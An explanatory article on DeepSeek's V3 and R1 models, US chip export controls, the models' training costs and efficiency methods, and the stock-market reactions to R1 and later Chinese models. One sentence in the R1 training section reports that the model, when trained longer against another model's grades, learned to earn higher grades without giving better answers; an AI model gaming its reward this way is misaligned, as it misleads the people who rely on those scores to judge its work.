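# DeepSeek R1, US chip export controls and the idea of an AI race with China

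## What did DeepSeek release, and which chip rules was China under at the time?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model (a program that answers questions and writes text). DeepSeek reported that R1 performed as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on mathematics and programming problems, and it let anyone download R1 for free. For more than two years, the United States had been using export controls (rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad) to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. R1 therefore set off a dispute over whether the controls had failed and how far Chinese developers trailed American ones, and many people took it as a sign that the two countries were in a race. Much of that dispute depends on which chips a Chinese company could legally buy and when.

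### The company and its models

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer Capital Management, which Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade by algorithm. He founded DeepSeek in 2023 to do research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. High-Flyer supplied money and, more unusually, chips. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the fund had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. The A100 was then the best AI chip made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Only four other companies in China owned as many, all of them big technology firms. Trading firms also employ engineers to make computations fractions of a second faster, and CSIS attributes part of DeepSeek's later skill to that experience.

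Developers need chips both to train AI models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds a model huge quantities of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Running the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference. A training run occupies a large group of linked chips for weeks or months and then ends, while the computation needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

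In V2, released in May 2024, DeepSeek tried out two efficiency techniques that it kept in its later models. The first, "mixture of experts", builds the model from many small networks and passes each piece of text through only a few of them. The second, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data that the model has to hold in memory about the text so far. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) says V2 proved that both work.

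R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model, followed on 20 November 2024. Such models work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering, and The Decoder, a technology news site, explained at the launch that their answers improve the longer they reason. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems, and published a curve showing that its score rose steadily with the length of the chain. Users could read the whole chain, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary, but they could not yet download the model.

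Reasoning models also changed what developers need chips for. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, developers train models to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. The finished model gives better answers the more computation it uses on each question, so a shortage of chips for inference limits the quality of the answers as well as the number of customers a developer can serve.

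DeepSeek released V3, which is not a reasoning model, on 26 December 2024. Before DeepSeek announced it, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the files in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. The download was 688 gigabytes, and the model was much larger than the biggest that the American company Meta had released. According to DeepSeek (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word), and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The cost that DeepSeek reported for the training run was so low that it caused controversy.

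R1 arrived less than four weeks later. DeepSeek made it by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to V3's base model, and DeepSeek (2025) said this took very little human-labelled data. The claim that R1 equalled o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning was at first based on DeepSeek's own tests. The company also released six smaller models with R1, made by distillation, which means training them on R1's outputs.

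V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters ("weights") and run them on their own machines. Once copies are out, nobody can recall them. DeepSeek calls the models "open source", a term that many people reserve for releases that also include the training data. R1's permissive MIT License allows commercial use, and DeepSeek expressly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that outside developers adapt open-weight models to special tasks, and that the best of these adaptations repeatedly equalled or beat the official versions in every size class.

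Most of the public first encountered DeepSeek through its phone app. The app had been available since 10 January and, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), ran on V3. Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* reports that it ranked 31st among free apps in Apple's US store a couple of days before it took first place from ChatGPT on Sunday 26 January. Nvidia's share price fell sharply the next day.

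### The chip rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export controls. Its reasons for the chip rules have always been military. The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. The revision a year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), added an explicit concern with frontier AI, the most capable models in existence, and listed uses from target recognition to cyber attacks.

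The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (December 2024) listed "two primary objectives". These were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry. The aims went beyond refusing chips to military buyers. BIS had argued in 2022 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, made it hard to tell whether goods would serve civilian or military purposes.

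BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It had already sent notices to Nvidia and its competitor AMD in late August limiting exports, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. The rule restricted chipmaking tools as well as chips, and for most sales of the listed chips to China BIS would presume that the answer to a licence application was no. A chip came under the rule only if it met two conditions at once:

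- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second lands exactly on the line.

Connection speed matters because training splits one calculation across many chips, which have to keep passing intermediate results to each other. But the rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a chip of any speed stayed legal to export if its connections were slow enough.

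US officials expected that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design anything better that complied with the rule. According to CSIS, which spoke to people in government and industry, they had missed that Nvidia builds tiny fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on the A100, which lowered its connection speed but not its computing speed, and could legally sell the result to China as the A800. The H800, the Chinese version of the newer H100, needed only minor redesign. Chinese companies bought both in enormous numbers. Exact figures do not exist, but Nvidia's sales to China in the year to October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, including some chips with little use in AI. Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood the problem by December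 2022, while RAND says November. BIS did not act until October 2023.

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. CSIS considers this credible, at least for V3, because many of the model's engineering tricks are ones a developer would use to work around slow connections between chips. DeepSeek may also have had other chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, said DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 10,000 H100s, which no one could legally have sold them, and some Chinese media reported that R1 was trained using H100s.

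The October 2023 revision formally took effect on 17 November. BIS wrote that it had learned that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the connection-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the rule. It also added a test of performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many small chips. A chip with a score of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Sellers of chips in a band just below these thresholds had to notify BIS, which could then object.

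The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever in the world it took delivery, according to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). BIS only asked for public comments on remote access, which means renting chips in someone else's data centre abroad. The revision did not affect chips already delivered, so DeepSeek could keep using its H800s in 2024.

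Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. The table gives Nvidia's ratings for the server versions of the three chips.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 | Never |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 | 2023, until the October revision |
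| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | From 2024; still legal when R1 came out |

The H100 and the H800 each score about 15,800 (their speed multiplied by 16 bits), more than three times the limit. The H800 was legal in the summer of 2023 only because its chip-to-chip bandwidth was 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600, and it became illegal to sell when the rules dropped the bandwidth test. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the notification requirement begins for all but the densest chips. The H20 is not dense because it is a slow chip on a large piece of silicon.

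The H20 is much worse than the H800 for training. According to RAND, its computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits inference, because a model writing a long answer has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly.

Memory was also the main new target of the controls that BIS announced on 2 December 2024, three and a half weeks before V3's release. They restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, which Chinese designers needed for their own chips. BIS also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members can receive listed American goods only under licence. The H20 remained on sale, so Chinese companies that could no longer freely import the memory could still import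 it built into an H20. Lin and Heim urged the government to close that gap. They also pointed out that the whole process was slow. The press had reported in July that a ban on the memory was coming, which gave Chinese firms about five months to stockpile it.

The last rule of this period, the AI Diffusion rule, came out on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 and in the final days of the Biden administration. Earlier rules dealt mainly with China and countries under American arms embargoes, but this one extended the licence requirement to most of the world. Little changed for China, since BIS kept the presumption of denial for licence applications. The rule was meant to keep chips from reaching Chinese users through other countries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies could buy without limit,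 and orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence. Buyers elsewhere without special security clearance shared a cap of about 50,000 chips per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington.

The rule also covered models for the first time. Companies would need permission to send the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to much of the world. Open-weight models were exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), so an American company could still have published a model the way DeepSeek did.

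None of this was binding when R1 appeared. Exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Under the Trump administration, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

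## How much did V3 and R1 cost, and what did the cost show?

V3 became famous for its reported cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure in the model's technical report by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price. Commentators compared it with the hundreds of millions, or even billions, of dollars that American companies spend on AI, and investors took it as a sign that the world would need fewer chips. The figure is probably about right, but it covers only one training run, so the fair comparison is with the cost of other training runs.

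### What the published figures cover

Engineers measure training in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. V3's main training stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so this stage lasted just under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the last stage, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

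DeepSeek-AI warned in the same passage that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments. It omits other things too:

- Failed attempts. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study of DeepSeek, told a House committee that the company had run hundreds of experiments to gain the insights it needed for the final run. DeepSeek says that it never had to return the final run to an earlier saved state, so a bill for that run alone contains almost nothing for failure.
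- Salaries. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, put the staff at about 150 and repeated a claim that promising candidates received offers above $1.3 million.
- The purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), guessed that 50,000 chips of this generation cost about $1 billion. At that price, $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $40 million.
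- The model that wrote some of the training data. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to produce reasoning examples for V3's last stage, and 5,000 hours cannot include the training of that model.

Allen also told the committee that the figure leaves out the last training stage. In fact DeepSeek counted it, at $10,000.

Outsiders can check part of the arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, calculated that this was only about 23% of what 2,048 H800s could do in 55 days at top speed. Large training runs always fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. Outsiders can count the parameters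 in the downloaded model but, as Amodei pointed out, not the tokens used to train it.

DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025. It then appeared in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a paper in *Nature* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The total was $294,000, again at $2 an hour:

| Step | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
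| Training R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 is the price of turning V3's base model into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly added it to the roughly $6 million for V3, but others reported it as what R1 cost. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* followed the figure with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training "foundational" models had cost much more than $100 million, but the DeepSeek model that fits that description is V3. The $294,000 also excludes trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by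 OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained some of their abilities at no cost to DeepSeek.

Patel and colleagues had argued in January that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computation to avoid revealing that it had more chips than it had suggested. The disclosure settled that suspicion, since R1's 147,000 hours come to only about 5% of V3's total. Epoch AI had also guessed too high, putting R1's cost at around $1 million, because it assumed that each training step used some 65,000 sample answers when DeepSeek used 512.

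### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

The number of chips DeepSeek owned is much less certain than the cost of its training runs. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that about 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 or so were H100s. The two companies shared the chips and used them for financial trading, serving users and research.

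As the number spread, people simplified it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Amodei said the same in interviews and then corrected himself. If the 30,000 chips that Patel and colleagues did not itemise were H20s, the whole stock had the raw computing speed of about 24,500 H100s, so the mistake roughly doubles DeepSeek's training capacity.

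The H100s are the most sensitive part of the estimate because DeepSeek could not have bought them legally. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that American officials had suspected DeepSeek of having such chips. Nvidia confirmed only that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect.

The spending estimates vary just as widely. Patel and colleagues estimated about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them, but in the same article they said they were confident only that hardware spending was well above $500 million. Amodei's guess for the chips alone falls between $500 million and $1.6 billion. Even $500 million is about ninety times the cost of V3's final run. DeepSeek could have completed that run on 10,000 H800s in under twelve days, so it must have used most of its machines for other work most of the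 time.

Amodei wrote that American companies also own far more chips than any single model needs, and that DeepSeek's stock, if the reports were true, was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. He has a commercial interest in playing down DeepSeek's advantage, but the final training run is only part of any laboratory's expenses, and the popular comparison set DeepSeek's smallest figure against its competitors' largest. Patel and colleagues remarked that if the final run were the whole expense, Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions of dollars.

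### How DeepSeek saved computation

The biggest saving comes from V3 using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token. By the formula of six operations per active parameter per token, V3 needs about one eighteenth of the computation per token that a dense model of the same size would.

Each of V3's 61 layers except the first three contains 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that handles every token. A component called a router scores the 256 for each token and picks the top eight. Routers tend to pick some experts more often than others, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustment to each expert's score that affects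 only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the software slightly lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. In a test on a model of 229 billion parameters, this method raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by about a point.

Mixture of experts predated V3. Mercer and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London traced it through Google's GShard of 2020 and the Mixtral model of January 2024, and concluded that V3's architecture was not a surprise.

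Multi-head latent attention, the other technique that DeepSeek kept from V2, saves memory. A model uses every earlier token when it generates a new one, so it stores two lists of numbers per token in each layer to avoid recomputing them. With V3's dimensions, the standard method would store 32,768 numbers. V3 stores 576, from which it can reconstruct the rest. The technique did little to lower the $5.576 million, because the stored lists matter when a model generates text, and pretraining only processes existing text. It made the finished model cheaper to run and helped with R1, whose training consists largely of generating answers.

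DeepSeek charged users about $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Lower running costs explain only part of this difference. Epoch AI attributed most of it to OpenAI's large profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google had released a comparable reasoning model a month earlier at a lower price than R1.

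DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. An 8-bit format can represent only a narrow range of values, so programmers rescale the numbers to fit. When a large table is rescaled as a whole, a single extreme value can push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled in small groups, such as 128 numbers at a time, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. The H800 also rounds running totals too coarsely in this mode, so the software moved them to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

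DeepSeek-AI said it was the first to demonstrate 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues said leading American laboratories had been doing this for some time. Both claims can be true if those laboratories had not published their results.

The chips also had to exchange data. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token's data had to travel to its experts and back at each layer. By DeepSeek's figures, V3's data moved at 160 gigabytes per second within a server but only 50 between servers. (Nvidia rates the H800's links within a server at 400, but that is a theoretical maximum that adds up both directions.) Epoch AI estimated that if all the traffic had used the slower network, sending data to the experts in just one direction of the calculation would have taken eleven of the training run's 55 days, and all the traffic together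 could have taken longer than the run itself.

DeepSeek dealt with this in three ways:

- It allowed each token to visit at most four servers. The data crossed the slow network once per server, and the faster links inside distributed it to the right chips.
- It worked on two batches of text at once, in a schedule it called DualPipe. While the chips computed on one batch, the other batch's data was in transit, so they rarely had to wait.
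- It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800 for moving data, and wrote low-level instructions to control them.

This part of the design was the most direct response to the chip restrictions. By Epoch AI's figures, the H800's links to neighbouring chips run at less than half the H100's speed in a common type of exchange. Using 15% of each chip to handle traffic was a sacrifice, and DeepSeek-AI asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job. But the slowest network was the one between servers, which American companies also use to connect H100s, and any laboratory training a model of this kind would want to hide the delays. The company's claim that DualPipe saves time even where communication is light also suggests that the design was useful for more than coping with the restrictions.

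Any laboratory would want the other methods. Mixture of experts makes slow links more of a problem, so a company that cared only about the H800's weakness would have avoided it. A general shortage of chips better explains why DeepSeek worked so hard to save computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper on how far progress depends on computing power, quotes Liang as saying "Money has never been the problem for us". He said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Even so, a company with plenty of chips gains from the same methods, because it can use the saved computation for a larger model.

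R1's extra training was cheap for a different reason, which is that software could mark the answers. Guo and colleagues started with V3's base model and gave it mathematics problems and programming tasks. A program compared each mathematics answer with the known one and ran the code against a set of tests, so nobody had to write example solutions or grade the reasoning. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the required format, and the two carried equal weight.

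For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method scored each answer relative to the others. It subtracted the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four answers were right and earned 1 while the other 12 earned 0, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer would then score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made whatever led to the right answers more likely. The usual method needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will do. DeepSeek's method doesn't, which saves memory and computation.

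R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 10,000 training steps. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 with a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. The approach works best where a program can check the answer. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use another model's grades. It used them only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training R1 learned to get higher grades without giving better answers.

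None of this depended on the H800, and other groups could do it too. Mercer and colleagues describe a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that applied a similar method to a model about a hundredth of V3's size, using only 8,000 problems, and raised the model's AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. Amodei attributed R1's low cost to its timing. He said reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that all companies were spending little on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. He expected the cost of competing to rise quickly as companies used up the easy improvements.

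### Did the cost break a trend?

The cost of training a model to a given level had been falling for years before V3. Amodei argued that an extrapolation of this trend already led to a model like V3. His calculation goes as follows:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. This was a guess. In 2020 his team had estimated 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone, and he thought that progress had sped up since and that better hardware and more efficient use of it added to the fall.
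2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his example of a leading American model, nine to twelve months before he wrote. Over that time, the trend predicts a three- to fourfold fall.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet. Amodei allowed a factor of two for this, meaning that a model as weak as V3 would have cost half as much as Sonnet to begin with.
4. Four times two is eight, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would be exactly on trend.

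Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost 5.4 times as much as V3. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

That claim is somewhat stronger than his own numbers support. V3 came before the essay, and he elsewhere puts the gap between the two models at seven to ten months. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that interval, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling for quality. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of trend if Sonnet cost more. The description of Sonnet's cost as "a few" tens of millions fits either case.

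The allowance for quality is also open to dispute. *Anthropic CEO*, a critical post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that Amodei measured the time gap from one version of Sonnet but called a newer version better at coding. In DeepSeek's own tests, that newer version, from October 2024, solved 50.8% of a set of real software problems against V3's 42.0%, but only 16.0% of the AIME problems against V3's 39.2%, so no single factor can describe the difference in quality. If V3 is compared with the newer Sonnet, it was only two months behind, and the trend would explain very little of the saving.

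Epoch AI compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model from April 2024, without relying on secret figures. Llama took about twice as much computation to train and did significantly worse on tests. Halving the computation in eight months is equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 2.8 a year. This is a minimum, since V3 was also the better model, and it is compatible with Amodei's fourfold figure. Epoch AI attributed the difference to ordinary algorithmic progress. It said that Llama lacked many of the improvements in V3's design and that DeepSeek may also have had better data.

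The best evidence that V3 beat the trend is a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million H800 hours with Llama's 30.84 million hours on better H100 chips. V3 matched or surpassed Llama with one eleventh of the chip time. In DeepSeek's tests of the base models, V3 scored 61.6 against Llama's 49.0 on competition mathematics problems and 64.4 against 52.8 on a hard test of academic knowledge, while Llama kept a small lead on some reading tests. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, they should have fallen 1.8-fold in that time, so V3 was about six times cheaper than the trend from Llama predicts.

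How impressive V3's lower GPU hours are depends on how efficient Llama was. Meta had built a dense model, which used all 405 billion parameters on every token, eleven times as many as V3's 37 billion. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so mixture of experts can account for nearly the whole difference in hours. DeepSeek deserves credit for making the technique work at this scale with slower links between chips. But Meta's model was a poor guide to what the most efficient laboratories could do by then.

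Comparing costs in dollars adds another distortion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares DeepSeek's figure with estimates from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The table adds Amodei's remark about Sonnet and, for models whose chip-hours are public, the cost at the rental rate DeepSeek assumed.

| Model | Release | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Published cost |
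|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not public | – | $79 million (AI Index) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Not public | – | $192 million (AI Index) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Not public | – | "A few $10M's" (Amodei) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.84 million | $62 million | $170 million (AI Index) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million | $5.6 million (DeepSeek) |

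The AI Index's estimate of $170 million for the same Llama run is almost three times what DeepSeek's method would give. It works out to about $5.50 per chip-hour, and at that rate V3 would have cost about $15 million. Priced the same way, the Llama run cost about eleven times as much as V3, not the thirty times implied by the popular comparison of $170 million with $5.6 million.

Comparing V3 with GPT-4 tests the trend over a longer period. GPT-4 cost $79 million in March 2023. If costs fell fourfold each year, a model of the same quality would cost about $7 million in December 2024. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 and cost between $5.6 million and $15 million, depending on the price of a chip-hour, which puts it close to the trend or moderately ahead of it.

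V3 was therefore far cheaper than the best American model that anyone could download, and roughly in line with the cost trend among leading companies. A firmer conclusion would require the training costs of the closed American models, which their makers have not published. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind those companies in software efficiency. Amodei thought V3 contained impressive engineering, but he saw only one new and geopolitically significant fact, which was that the first company to demonstrate the expected fall in cost was Chinese.

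## Why did markets fall a week after the release?

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out $589 billion in market value, a record for a single day (Reinicke, *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*). Investors feared that developers could now make good AI with far fewer expensive chips. Yet DeepSeek had published V3's training cost on 26 December and R1 on 20 January, so the evidence was already between a week and a month old. By 27 January, mainly, more investors had heard of DeepSeek and their interpretation of its figures had changed. They turned out to be wrong about chip sales, which more than doubled by late 2026.

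### Between the release and the fall

US stock exchanges were closed on 20 January, a public holiday, so investors could first trade on the news of R1 on Tuesday the 21st. The first four trading days passed without much reaction. According to Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, most of the price movement came between the close on Friday the 24th and the close on Monday the 27th.

R1 drew immediate attention in machine-learning circles, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), but wider public interest took longer to build. In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), Zhao tracked Google searches for "DeepSeek" in the US. They jumped on the day of the release, kept climbing and peaked on 28 January, the day after markets fell.

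Investors learned some new things that week. The app's rise to the top of Apple's US store on the Sunday showed that ordinary users liked it, and outsiders had had several days to check DeepSeek's claims about R1. But neither was a reason to expect lower chip sales, and a popular app needs more chips to run. Investors were worried by talk that the model was cheap and ran on less advanced chips, which Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) describes as growing "buzz" over the weekend. That information had been available in V3's technical report since December.

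R1 could be seen as giving the December cost figure a new meaning, because it showed that DeepSeek could turn a cheap model into a rival of o1 within weeks. That is a good reason for investors to have seen R1 as a threat after ignoring V3, which trailed the best reasoning models. But it would explain a fall on 21 January, the day after R1's release. The remaining delay looks like the time it took for the news to spread and for people to believe it.

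Doubts about the cost were also public before the market opened on Monday. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied "Lmao no" on Sunday when someone asked whether DeepSeek had really worked on a very small budget. The detailed case for doubting the cost came too late for anyone selling on Monday, because Patel and colleagues did not publish their estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending until 31 January.

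The reaction to DeepSeek's next big release suggests that the market's fall after R1 depended heavily on how investors interpreted the news. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which cost users $0.87 per million output tokens, well under half of R1's price at launch, and could run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. V4 looked like worse news for Nvidia than R1 had, but Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, says it shocked markets less. By then investors were used to cheap Chinese models and had watched chip sales grow for more than a year.

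### Which companies lost value

The "second shock" in Gordon's title was Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled on 16 July 2026. This time investors reacted within a day. Taboga compared the two episodes using closing share prices on the first and last days of each period, which spans one trading day for R1 and two for K3.

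| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
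| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 the worst hit were those that supply AI developers. Besides Nvidia, the chip designer Broadcom fell 17.4%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*, and Reinicke mentions falls at the power companies Vistra and Constellation. Meta, which buys chips in large quantities, rose. This is roughly what would happen if investors expected AI to need fewer chips and less electricity, since sellers would lose business and buyers would save money. Microsoft and Alphabet fit this pattern less well. They are also large buyers but fell, perhaps because they earn money from AI models too or have invested in companies that do.

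Taboga argues that K3 was different news from R1. R1's output had cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1's. K3's output cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests therefore cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors learned that one more company could sell a model of this quality at about this price, but they had little reason to conclude that AI had become much cheaper to make.

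That would be worst for companies in the same position as Moonshot. Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend on their models for income, fell furthest, while Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models alongside much larger businesses, barely moved. According to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*, Goldman Sachs similarly attributed the losses to investors' worries about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay in the lead.

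The contrast in the table is weaker than it looks. Zhipu and MiniMax were not publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody can know whether R1 would have hurt their shares as much. Their shares had also fallen before K3. FT Chinese's *From scarcity to execution* reports that the two companies had together lost more than HK$400 billion in value ahead of 8 and 9 July, when early investors became free to sell. That change was set to triple the number of Zhipu shares that could be traded.

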